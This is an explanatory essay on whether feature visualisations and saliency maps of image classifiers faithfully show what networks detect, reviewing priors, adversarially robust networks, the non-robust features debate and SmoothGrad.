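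Fel's team showed MACO images of ImageNet classes to six other networks. When the images came from a ResNet, the other networks recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of them, compared with 20 to 64 per cent of images made by the Fourier method. In a study with 174 participants, MACO images also helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs would get a higher score for a class, whereas Fourier images gave no significant benefit. The recognition result shows that MACO images contain patterns many networks associate with the class, but not that the network under study relies on those patterns more than on others.

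### Removing an obstacle or changing the objective

The word "barrier" can mean two things. In the strict sense, a readable image is already a maximum of the unit's activation, but noise keeps the search from reaching it. In a looser sense, the images that maximise activation are noisy, so the researcher has to maximise something else to learn what the unit detects in photographs.

A small calculation shows how the two come apart. Let s be the strength of a smooth pattern in the image and n the strength of a fine one, and let the activation be

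a = 6s − s² + 10n − n²

The only maximum is at s = 3 and n = 5, where the activation is 34. From a blank image, 50 steps of ordinary ascent with a step size of 0.05 bring s to 2.98 and n to 4.97, so the fine pattern dominates. If preconditioning slows the fine direction by a factor of 100, the same 50 steps bring s to 2.98 but n to only 0.24. The image looks clean only because the search stopped early, since n reaches 4.97 again after 5,000 steps.

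A penalty of 9n² has a more lasting effect because it moves the maximum to s = 3 and n = 0.5, and the search stays there however long it runs. The activation there is only 13.75.

The methods described so far differ in what they do to the original maxima:

| Method | What it changes | What happens to the original maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent in the Fourier basis, blurring the gradient | How fast the search moves in each direction | They stay, but the search may reach a different one |
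| Total-variation penalty, blurring the image | Adds a cost for fine detail | They move |
| Random shifts, rotations, crops and noise | Replaces the activation with its average over altered copies | They generally move |
| Learned generator | Allows only pictures that the generator can make | Most are out of reach |
| MACO's fixed magnitudes | Allows only pictures with average magnitudes | Most are out of reach |

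Two tests can distinguish the cases. The first measures the finished image's activation without any penalty or transformation and compares it with the activation an unconstrained search achieves. The second removes the prior and continues with ordinary ascent from the finished image. If the image hardly changes, it was already a maximum of the activation, and the prior only helped the search find it. If the noise returns, the image depended on the prior or on stopping early.

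Olah's team had mixed evidence on whether preconditioning leads the search to different maxima or only speeds it up, and they left the question open. Their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the searches had not converged and the preconditioner might only have been speeding them up. But with all other priors switched off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it leads to different maxima. The question still seems to be open, because *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) claims only that working with frequencies can "potentially" alter which maximum the search reaches.

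The evidence is clearer for random transformations. Fel and his co-authors removed the parts of each method in turn on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and recorded the class score of the resulting images. MACO images scored 5.05 on average with both random crops and added noise, 8.18 without the crops, and 11.7 without either. Removing the transformations from the Fourier method raised the score from 3.22 to 12.4. The images also became less like natural photographs of the class. Since these much noisier images activate the network more than twice as strongly as the readable ones, the methods in practice change the objective rather than help the search find high-scoring images that noise had kept it from reaching.

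The same figures show that an image can have a natural balance of frequencies without looking natural. Without crops or noise, MACO still fixes the magnitudes, but its images reach almost the same class score as those from the unrestricted Fourier search. They are also slightly farther from real photographs on one standard measure, at 324.5 compared with 312.5. The search can evidently raise the score by arranging the phases, so adversarial patterns don't have to consist of excess high-frequency energy.

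These results do not fit the strict argument that a prior only helps the search reach an image it was already optimizing for. A defender of the barrier view can accept them and reply that the aim was to understand how networks behave in real life, and that the image with the highest possible activation may be a poor guide to that. But the defender then needs separate evidence that optimizing the new objective shows what the unit detects in photographs.

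### The same search on robust networks

If strides, pooling and the search procedure were enough to cause the noise, it should appear in every network with the same architecture. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet and a simplified version of it with nine broad classes. Starting from photographs or noise, they took 200 steps of plain gradient ascent, without penalties or random transformations, to activate single neurons in the layer before the class scores.

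The standard network's images usually looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting point, while the robust network's images showed recognisable patterns. A given neuron in the robust network produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the neuron most also contained that pattern. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) went further in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* and used plain gradient ascent on a robust network's class scores to generate and edit images.

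The architecture and the search were the same, so the difference must come from the weights. Strides and pooling add patterns to the gradient, but a network with the same strides and pooling can still give readable images, so the first half of the second premise is not a full explanation.

The second half of the claim, that the patterns play no part on natural images, may still be true. In the example with 10,000 faint pixels, an attacker can exploit both z and the faint pixels, so adversarial training would discourage the network from using either. Both changes would make the picture cleaner, although the network relied on the faint pixels and not on z. The loss of accuracy is a hint that robust training removes some useful patterns. On ImageNet, the standard network classified 76.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly and the robust one 57.9 per cent. On the nine broad classes, the figures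 were 98.0 and 92.4 per cent. But these totals can't show that accuracy fell because of the patterns missing from the cleaner pictures.

Another possible reply is that robust training smooths the gradients. On this account, both networks may detect similar things, but the standard network's activation changes so erratically from one image to the next that ascent gets lost in small details. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton provide some support for this, because they obtained readable images without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f with its average over noisy copies of the image:

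f̂(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For most of their images they used a ResNet-50 that Cohen and two other researchers had trained on noisy photographs for an earlier paper. They typically set σ to 0.5, and at each of 300 steps they averaged the gradient of the chosen class's score over 20 noisy copies. The images came to resemble the class but often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes. The search produced scattered fragments of the object when σ was small and tended to produce one whole object when σ was large.

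Unlike a standard network, a smoothed one has a fixed limit on how fast its class probabilities can change as the image changes. Kaur and her co-authors restate the theorem that sets this limit. It expresses the smoothed probability of a class as a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. This number can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of L2 distance. With σ = 0.5, raising a class from 50 to 97.7 per cent therefore requires changing the image by a distance of at least 1.

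Averaging over noisy copies is also one of the transformations that MACO applies to networks not trained to be robust. Kaur and colleagues in effect combined this kind of prior with a network trained on noisy images. They never tested the averaging on a network trained on clean images, so we can't tell from their comparisons whether the averaging or the training makes the images readable. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly less developed, so heavy averaging within each step isn't essential. Kaur and colleagues did not claim to know why robustness and readable gradients go together.

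Engstrom and colleagues offer some evidence that adversarial training does more than smooth the network close to its training images. They changed one photograph, within a limit on the L2 length of the change, to make its activations in the last hidden layer match those of an unrelated photograph. In the standard network, the activations matched closely after small changes that left the first photograph looking much the same. In the robust network, they did not come close until the limit was far larger than the 3 units used in its training. Training therefore affected the network well beyond the small region covered by the training attacks, but the network might simply be smooth over a much larger region.

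Even if smoothing is only part of the cause, readable images from a robust network may be unreliable evidence about the features a standard network uses. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) found that robust networks respond to larger-scale structure and rely less on fine texture. The images may therefore omit textures that matter to the standard network, even if they accurately show what the robust network detects.

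### What the prior contributes to the image

The third premise is that what remains after applying a prior is what the unit detects. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, questioned whether a picture can show this without reinterpreting it. He argued that the internal states of a network are "non-concepts" with no equivalent in everyday experience. A picture means nothing to a person until a prior expresses the network's state in terms of natural images, so it is readable only because the researcher has already decided what sort of thing it may show.

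His example is a project by Gabriel Goh, who visualised a classifier that Yahoo had built to detect pornography. Goh used a learned generator to make images ranging from the most to the least pornographic. The least pornographic ones showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thought the training data had probably included such scenes as negative examples. Offert objected that "not pornographic" is not a positive concept, and that turning it into landscapes introduced a human bias. The example also raises a difficulty for the third premise, because the generator could produce only certain kinds of pictures, so the landscapes alone cannot show how much came from the classifier.

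Offert's argument has a partial answer. Olah's team applied the same priors to every unit and got images of dog fur from one and of balls from another. The priors cannot explain that difference, so the network must have contributed something. But the images show only which natural-looking pattern activates each unit most, and a unit may also respond to patterns that the priors exclude.

A prior does not always produce a recognisable feature, either. Olah and his co-authors wrote that even with their full set of techniques, the neurons in GoogLeNet's last hidden layer did not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. Engstrom's team used this as an argument against priors. They also made images from a standard VGG16 with random shifts and rotations, and judged them much less clear than the unregularised images from their robust network. However, part of the problem may be looking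 at single neurons, since several features may share a neuron.

### Tuning for readability

Priors have many settings, and researchers usually choose them by looking at the results. By default, Olah's team made their images with 2,560 steps, two rounds of random shifts, five possible scalings and eleven possible rotations between −5 and 5 degrees. An essay also titled *Feature Visualization*, on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, argues that such choices amount to a second optimisation. After the program adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, researchers adjust the program until the pictures make sense to them, so the methods are "implicitly optimized for human intelligibility".

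The essay compares this with exploratory data analysis in psychology. A researcher who tries many analyses and keeps one that gives a significant result has found a hypothesis worth testing but has not yet tested it. Similarly, readable images cannot confirm that a network has learned features that people can understand, because the researchers would have kept adjusting the method if the images had been unreadable. According to the essay, the images are still useful for suggesting hypotheses, and they show the most intelligible part of what a unit does. The second premise requires the high-frequency patterns to be absent from natural images, and the essay adds that nobody has conclusively proved this.

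This objection removes one argument for the third premise, namely that a meaningful image must be correct, but it does not show that any particular visualisation is wrong. The remedy is to fix the method in advance, or tune it on something other than appearance, and then check its predictions on photographs not used in the tuning. Muzellec and colleagues did something like this for saliency maps. They chose how much high-frequency content to filter out using a score based on how the network's output changes as pixels are removed from or restored to an image, and then evaluated the filter on other images. They acknowledged that better metrics might change their results.

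The scores for feature visualisation depend more on appearance. Two of the three that Fel and colleagues proposed measure how closely the images resemble real photographs of the class, so a stronger prior would tend to improve both even if it hid part of what the network had learned. Fel and colleagues noted that a realistic image need not be a good explanation. They also noted that an image revealing a spurious feature, one that predicts the label only by accident of the data, may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images and so score worse.

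## The case that readable explanations hide predictive features

The barrier view begins with the search procedure and the network's layers, whereas the hiding view begins with the training data. Set out in steps, the argument of Ilyas and colleagues is:

1. Image datasets contain predictive non-robust features.
2. Standard networks rely on these features when they classify natural images.
3. Priors remove the features from explanations.
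4. A readable explanation of a standard network is therefore unfaithful to it, and anyone who wants explanations that are both readable and faithful must change the network's training.

The team's experiments directly support the claim about datasets. They support the claim about reliance only indirectly, because the team trained new networks instead of removing patterns from an existing network's input images. The claim about priors was an inference, and the team tested no explanation method.

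### Removing non-robust features from a training set

Ilyas and his co-authors first tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only the features a robust network uses. For each training image, they did the following:

1. Record the activations that the image produces in the robust network's last hidden layer.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Change this second image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent, so that its activations come close to the recorded ones.
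4. Give the result the label of the first image.

The starting image is random so that the features the robust network ignores will be useless for predicting the new label. Those features should stay roughly as they were in the starting image, where they had nothing to do with that label. The team then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The table gives the accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited by their L2 length. An attack of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, changes each value by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

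| How the network was trained | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training normally produces a network with almost no robustness, but on the robustified images it produced a partly robust one. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this refutes any claim that a particular architecture or training algorithm makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data.

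The control matters more for explanations. The control images look to people much like their random starting images, so their labels seem wrong, but a network trained on them classified 87.7 per cent of real images correctly. The team also ran the procedure from random noise, which is close to feature visualisation without a prior. The results resembled the original photographs when the team used the robust network, but not when it used the standard one. A network trained on the standard network's images still classified 45.6 per cent of real test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

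The paper comes closest here to testing what an unrestrained search produces. The result favours the view that readable explanations hide predictive features, because images that meant nothing to people contained enough information to classify photographs. But the search matched all the activations of one real photograph, whereas feature visualisation usually maximises a single activation, so the result may not apply to feature visualisation. The team also did not check whether a prior would have removed the information.

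### Training on images with the wrong labels

The next two experiments tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification on their own. Ilyas and his co-authors altered each training image, within an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until a standard network assigned it a chosen target class. They then labeled each altered image with its target class and trained a new network on these images.

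In one version they picked the target at random, so the visible content of an image barely predicts its label. In the other they always picked the next class on the list, so every picture of a dog has the label "frog". Here the visible content predicts the label during training, but a network that relies on it will misclassify the test images, which have their true labels.

| Accuracy on unaltered test images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
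|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The permuted version gives stronger evidence. A network that had learned only what people can see would classify nearly every dog as a frog, the next class on the list. The new network classified 43.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and put only 16.2 per cent in the next class. When the team built the same dataset by attacking a robust network instead, the network trained on it classified 5.8 per cent correctly and put 65.5 per cent in the next class, so it had learned mostly from the visible content.

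The attack on the standard network must therefore have added patterns that predict the label in natural images. The attack followed that network's gradient, so the network was sensitive to those patterns, and a pattern that moves the score and varies with the true class will normally contribute to the score on ordinary photographs. The experiment can't measure how much these patterns contribute, because the new network had no other useful pattern to learn and may depend on them far more heavily than the attacked network did.

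### Leaked cues and copied networks

The experiment with random targets has a flaw, which Goh (2019) measured in *Robust Feature Leakage*. The attack can make a robust feature weakly predict the new labels without reversing it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by 0.1. After the attack, images with the new label "cat" have values of 1.1 or −0.9, and images with the new label "dog" have values of 0.9 or −1.1. The average is now slightly higher for "cat", so a linear classifier could learn that higher values mean cat, which is right for every natural image.

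To estimate the size of this leak in practice, Goh trained a new linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. With the random-target images, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set. The CIFAR-10 figure to compare this with is 63.3 per cent. Goh used 88 per cent, which is the figure for nine-class ImageNet, so the leak may explain more of the result than he suggested. He also called his estimate a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features could leak more.

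With permuted targets, the same test gave an accuracy of 6.81 per cent. This is below chance because the robust features still match the original class rather than the new label. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the permuted version. Engstrom's team replied that they had designed that version partly to deal with this problem.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, proposed that the new network simply copies the old one. A linear classifier with d inputs can be recovered from its outputs on about d + 1 random points, even if the points are meaningless. Training on a large set of images labelled as the old network would label them might likewise transfer its behaviour to the new one. Wallace showed that learning from wrong labels works in other settings too. In one, a network trained on pictures of clothes learned to classify handwritten digits.

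Engstrom and colleagues answered that their result also holds when the new network has a different architecture, so copied weights can't explain it. They accepted that the new network acquires the old one's features, which was their own hypothesis. If a mediocre network labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network trained on its labels learns that green means frog, and for real frogs this is often right. Copying in this sense does little to weaken the view that readable explanations hide predictive features, because the dispute is about what the old network responds to, and whatever the new network copied turned out to work on natural images.

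### Attacks without predictive features

Nakkiran showed that an attack need not use predictive features. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design, each from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack made the target more confident in the wrong class and the ten others more confident in the true class. He then tested the resulting images on a newly trained network that he had not used in the attack.

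With a limit on the change to each pixel (an L∞ limit), the ordinary attack fooled the chosen network 99.6 per cent of the time and got the fresh network to give the same wrong answer 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's version fooled the chosen network 98.6 per cent of the time, but the fresh one only 0.8 per cent of the time. He then repeated the experiment with permuted targets. The next table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. A network that follows the perturbations gives the true class, and one that follows the visible content gives the next class on the list.

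| Attack used to build the CIFAR-10 training set | True class | Next class on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard network, L2 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust network, L2 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |

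The new network learned nothing about real images from the non-transferring attacks, even though their labels matched the attacked network's predictions just as the other attacks' labels did. This result counts against the idea that agreement alone lets one network copy another. It also fits an earlier finding by Ilyas and his co-authors, who trained five architectures on their permuted set. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original attacks. Engstrom's team reported that Nakkiran's dataset falls on the same trend line.

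They also cited their own 43.7 and 16.2 per cent as evidence that ordinary attacks contain more than a trace of predictive patterns. Nakkiran's results support this less clearly. In his L∞ version, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation, so which one it follows more often depends on the attack. It still followed the perturbation 23.7 per cent of the time, far more than the 2.5 per cent that his feature-free attack produced.

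Nakkiran drew a corollary from the permuted experiment. Perturbing each training image towards the next class but keeping its correct label produces the same dataset with the class names shifted by one. A network trained on it should therefore label unaltered test images as the previous class on the list 43.7 per cent of the time. It would often label cats as birds, although every cat in its training set looked like a cat and had the label "cat".

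Nakkiran's last example has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier can tell black from white under L∞ attacks as large as 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it matched 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The vulnerability came from memorising wrong labels, which forces the output to change sharply between nearly identical images.

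Engstrom and colleagues accepted both constructions but replied that fixing such bugs would not remove the adversarial examples that come from useful features.

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues used their test of retrained copies to address the remaining question of proportions. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that moved the copies' average output less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would.

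| Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32 | not reported | 3.5% |

At 8 steps, a common limit in research on CIFAR-10, bugs have nearly disappeared from the attacks on the standard network. Crawford's team suggest that gradient-based attacks favour predictive features because training shapes the loss around them. Feature visualisation changes an image by far more than 8 steps per value, so its noise might consist mostly of predictive patterns. This is an extrapolation, because the attacks started from photographs and stayed close to them.

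### Other images and other ways of training

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs in a few familiar classes. In April 2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reported the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. The researchers changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps. Networks trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five collections. Their accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.2 per cent on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 per cent, and 81.6 per cent on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

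The study had no version with permuted targets, so some of this accuracy may come from the kind of leak that Goh measured. The result is good evidence that the phenomenon extends beyond everyday photographs, but weaker evidence of how large it is.

The same researchers tested the networks on images corrupted by noise, blur or changes in contrast. On retinal scans, a standard network's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 27.7 per cent, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 72.6 to 60.9 per cent. Features that help on familiar images can therefore reduce accuracy on slightly different ones. An explanation that leaves out these features would miss a likely reason for the standard network's failure.

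*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* found a case in which a classifier was evidently vulnerable through features that were useless for its task. The task was to tell drones from everything else, and each classifier used one of three small pre-trained networks with fixed weights. With one of these networks, new classifiers trained on strongly attacked images did no better than chance, even on other images attacked in the same way. But these attacks changed pixel values by a quarter or a half of their full range, so almost any feature would have counted as non-robust. The pre-trained networks had also learned to recognise ImageNet classes, which may be why some of their features were useless for detecting drones.

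Li and colleagues varied the training method instead of the images. They used a network trained with labels to build a non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller ImageNet with 200 classes. New networks trained on it with labels reached 64.5 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary images give. Features from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images without seeing labels, reached only 14.1 per cent. For images built from robust features, the figures were 88.0 and 86.1 per cent respectively. Li's team compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training data to make a network associate it with a class.

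The comparison is limited because nobody planted these patterns, and they predict the class in unmodified photographs. The experimental design also somewhat favours the result, because the non-robust images contain whatever one network trained on labels responded to, and a diffusion model may depend on different non-robust patterns.

### Whether existing networks rely on these features

A direct test of whether classifiers rely on non-robust features would remove those features from natural images. Nobody can yet remove exactly those features, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Natural Jammers* by filtering out fine detail. They divided ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by which of two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, classified them correctly. Both networks were right on 66.1 per cent of the images, only the standard network on 10.0 per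 cent, and only the robust network on 4.3 per cent.

Comparing total accuracy can mislead because it hides some of the disagreement between the networks. On 10 per cent of the images, the standard network was right and the robust network was wrong. The reverse was true on some other images, which left the standard network only 5.7 points more accurate overall. Some of the disagreement would arise between any two separately trained networks, so the 10 per cent doesn't measure only what non-robust features contribute.

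Zhang's team then removed wave patterns finer than a set limit and tested the standard network on the filtered images. On images that only the standard network had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 100 to 23.7 per cent when the filter removed waves shorter than about 7.5 pixels. A milder filter, with a limit of about 4.5 pixels, reduced its accuracy from 100 to 85.1 per cent on images that both networks had classified correctly. These new errors amounted to about 10 per cent of the whole validation set. On images that only the robust network had classified correctly, the milder filter raised the standard network's accuracy from 0 to 31.8 per cent.

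These tests used an existing network and natural images, so they are more direct evidence of what a network relies on than the relabelling experiments are. The network evidently uses fine detail, which sometimes helps it and sometimes misleads it. But fine detail is not the same thing as non-robust features, since people use fine detail too. A filtered photograph is also an unusual image, which could confuse a network for other reasons. The team's choice of groups exaggerates the contrast as well, because accuracy can only fall in a group that starts at 100 per cent and only rise in one that starts at 0. Images near a decision boundary may also change class after almost any alteration.

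In another test, the team combined the fine waves of images that misled the standard network with the coarse waves of images that both networks classified correctly. The standard network gave these hybrids the misleading image's wrong class only 0.17 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent when the team recombined a misleading image's own fine and coarse waves. The effect of the fine waves therefore depends on the coarse waves they are combined with. If this is true of non-robust features more generally, a picture of a pattern on its own may not show what the pattern does, whether or not the picture was made with a prior.

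Ilyas and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jetley, Lord and Torr, who found patterns that mean nothing to people and can cause errors, but that networks need for ordinary classification. This finding and the filtering results make it likely that standard networks rely on non-robust features to some extent, although there is no figure yet for how much.

### Whether priors remove them

Besides *Feature Visualization*, Ilyas and his co-authors criticised SmoothGrad, which makes saliency maps less noisy, and a 2015 method for reconstructing images from a network's activations. They reasoned that non-robust features are unreadable, so readable pictures must lack them. This doesn't follow for every prior, because different priors remove different things.

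A penalty on high frequencies probably removes some predictive features. In a *Distill* comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify from the high-frequency part of images alone, so the frequencies the penalty suppresses contain information about the class. The filtering results suggest that an ordinary network uses some of that information.

Random transformations may behave differently. Crawford's team attacked CIFAR-10 images and then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. After an ordinary attack, 95.1 per cent of the images kept the wrong class. After attacks built by Nakkiran's method, 3.9 per cent kept the wrong class and 85.7 per cent returned to the original one. The transformations removed most of the bugs and kept most of the predictive changes, as a researcher would want a prior to do.

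This result conflicts with Nakano's suggestion that transformations destroy non-robust features. But it may depend on the training, because the network had learned from images altered in the same ways, which rewards features that survive those alterations. Researchers could test a prior directly by building the permuted dataset from perturbations found under it. If new networks trained on this dataset learned much less about real images than networks trained on a version built from ordinary attacks, the prior would have removed predictive features.

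### Seeking readability in training

The last step of the argument applies the prior to the network instead of the picture. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the pixel values of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for both classes and opposite means. The most accurate classifier weights each pixel by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose a linear classifier uses two pixels and weights each by its mean divided by its variance. The first pixel has a mean of 1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, so its weight is 1. The second has a mean of only 0.1 times the label, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so its weight is 0.1 / 0.0025 = 40. This classifier is right 98.7 per cent of the time. A saliency map would show the second pixel 40 times brighter than the first, and the second pixel supplies four fifths of the average score (40 × 0.1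 = 4, compared with 1 × 1 = 1). The second pixel is also non-robust, because a shift of 0.2 reverses the sign of its mean.

Ilyas and his co-authors proved that robust training changes the weights as if each pixel's variance σ² were larger:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

Here λ shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. With λ = 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.117, and both weights drop to about 0.85. The plain pixel now supplies about 91 per cent of the average score. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class means falls from 83 to 40 degrees, so the saliency map looks more like the real difference between the classes. Accuracy drops to 86.4 per cent. The map is easier to read because the classifier has changed, and it is still faithful to that classifier.

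The team describes robust training as a way of imposing a prior on the features a network learns. Robust training addresses the objection that readable explanations are unfaithful, but only for the newly trained network, not for a standard network already in use.

Changing the training images alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues trained a network normally on a robustified CIFAR-10 and attacked it with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value. Its accuracy under attack was only 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks altered predictive features, so the network had found non-robust features in images meant to contain none. The team's explanation is that the data do not determine which features a network will use, since many brittle features can combine into a robust one.

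Another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, separates bugs from non-robust features. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. In Crawford's tests it reduced the share of bugs among successful one-step attacks from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. But the average L2 change needed to alter a predictive feature was 0.38, the same as after standard training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. A network trained this way could therefore help show what causes the noise in feature visualisations. If its visualisations were much cleaner than those of a standard network, bugs would be responsible for much of the noise. If they were just as noisy, the noise would more likely come from features the network uses.

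### Whether people can understand a standard network

Some researchers conclude more broadly from this evidence that if standard networks depend on patterns that mean nothing to people, then people may never fully understand these networks through intuitive features such as ears, wheels and fur, however good their tools become. On this view, a complete explanation could exist, but not in terms of such features.

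The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. The relabelling experiments detected non-robust features only through the accuracy of new networks, and none identified an individual non-robust feature in a deep network. Crawford's team also cites studies suggesting that robust and non-robust features are closely entangled. If recognisable features are built from non-robust ones, researchers can't explain the readable part of a network and ignore the rest.

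The evidence does not support the stronger claim that nobody could understand these features at all. A feature can be non-robust and still be comprehensible. In the earlier example with 10,000 faint pixels, nobody would recognise the pattern from a picture, but one sentence describes the whole classifier: it averages the pixels, each with its own fixed sign. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed Goh's pictures of linear non-robust features as a first step towards visualising such features. Researchers might also use mechanistic interpretability to describe how a network computes a feature that resembles nothing familiar.

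The conclusion also doesn't necessarily apply to every accurate network. Ilyas and his co-authors give an example of two classes that a robust classifier can separate perfectly, although standard training would produce an equally accurate classifier that is not robust. In such a case, better training could remove the unreadable feature without lowering accuracy. We don't know whether photographs are like this. In the medical study, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

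## Saliency maps and the source of their noise

The gradient map of a standard network is usually grainy, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three explanations from earlier work. The first is that the map is accurate and the network's sensitivities really are grainy. The other two imply that the map is a poor picture of what the network does. One is that max pooling and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, make the class score piecewise linear, so the gradient jumps in meaningless ways between nearby images. The other is that the score has levelled off with respect to some important features, so their gradients are small and they don't stand out.

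### What the raw gradient measures

The raw gradient measures local sensitivity exactly, but people usually assume that the network relies on the bright pixels. The gradient can be large at pixels the network doesn't rely on and small at pixels it does.

A bright pixel in a saliency map may contribute nothing to the score, like z in the example with 10,000 faint pixels, and a dark one may contribute almost everything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a score 1 − e^(−5x), where x is the strength of a feature. At x = 1, removing the feature lowers the score by 0.993, but the gradient is only 0.034 because the curve is nearly flat there. The integrated gradients method avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It gives the full 0.993 in this example. However, the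 result depends on the baseline, and Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which switching from a black baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most features' attributions.

The gradient may also describe only a minute neighbourhood of the image. Suppose that a pixel with a value x between 0 and 1 contributes

x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

to the score. The contribution never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. At x = 0 the gradient is 11. This correctly predicts that raising the pixel by 0.0001 adds 0.0011 to the score. It also predicts that raising the pixel by 0.1 adds 1.1, when the true figure is about 0.09. A map of many such pixels would look like static, although every value in it would be correct.

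An attacker can exploit the ripples. If 10,000 pixels each contribute like this, moving every pixel to the nearest peak of its ripple raises the score by about 100, and no pixel moves more than 0.0031. Moving them all up by 0.0031 gains only 31 from the underlying trend. The static is therefore an accurate guide to how someone could attack this network, but a poor guide to how the network responds to visible differences between images. Sarpong and Commey note that small changes to an image can also drastically alter its explanation while hardly affecting the prediction.

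### SmoothGrad and its two interpretations

The best-known remedy comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*. It adds random noise to an image many times, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Here M is the original map, n is the number of copies, and each ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), Smilkov's team got sharper maps when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a σ of 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 copies.

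Many researchers describe SmoothGrad as a way of removing noise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), for instance, explains that averaging cancels the fluctuations and keeps the main signal. This happens with the rippling pixel. With σ = 0.15 and very many copies, the average gradient is 1, the slope of the trend. With only 50 copies, the average still varies by about 1 either way, so a lot of noise remains. The cancellation also requires the maps to keep their signs. If a program takes absolute values before averaging, the result is about 6.4 instead of 1.

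The other interpretation is that SmoothGrad accurately explains a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image gives the gradient of the network's average output over those copies. A SmoothGrad map that keeps the gradients' signs is therefore, apart from sampling error, the exact gradient of a smoothed network like the one Kaur and her co-authors used to generate images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) accordingly treats clear SmoothGrad maps and clear maps from robust networks as the same phenomenon.

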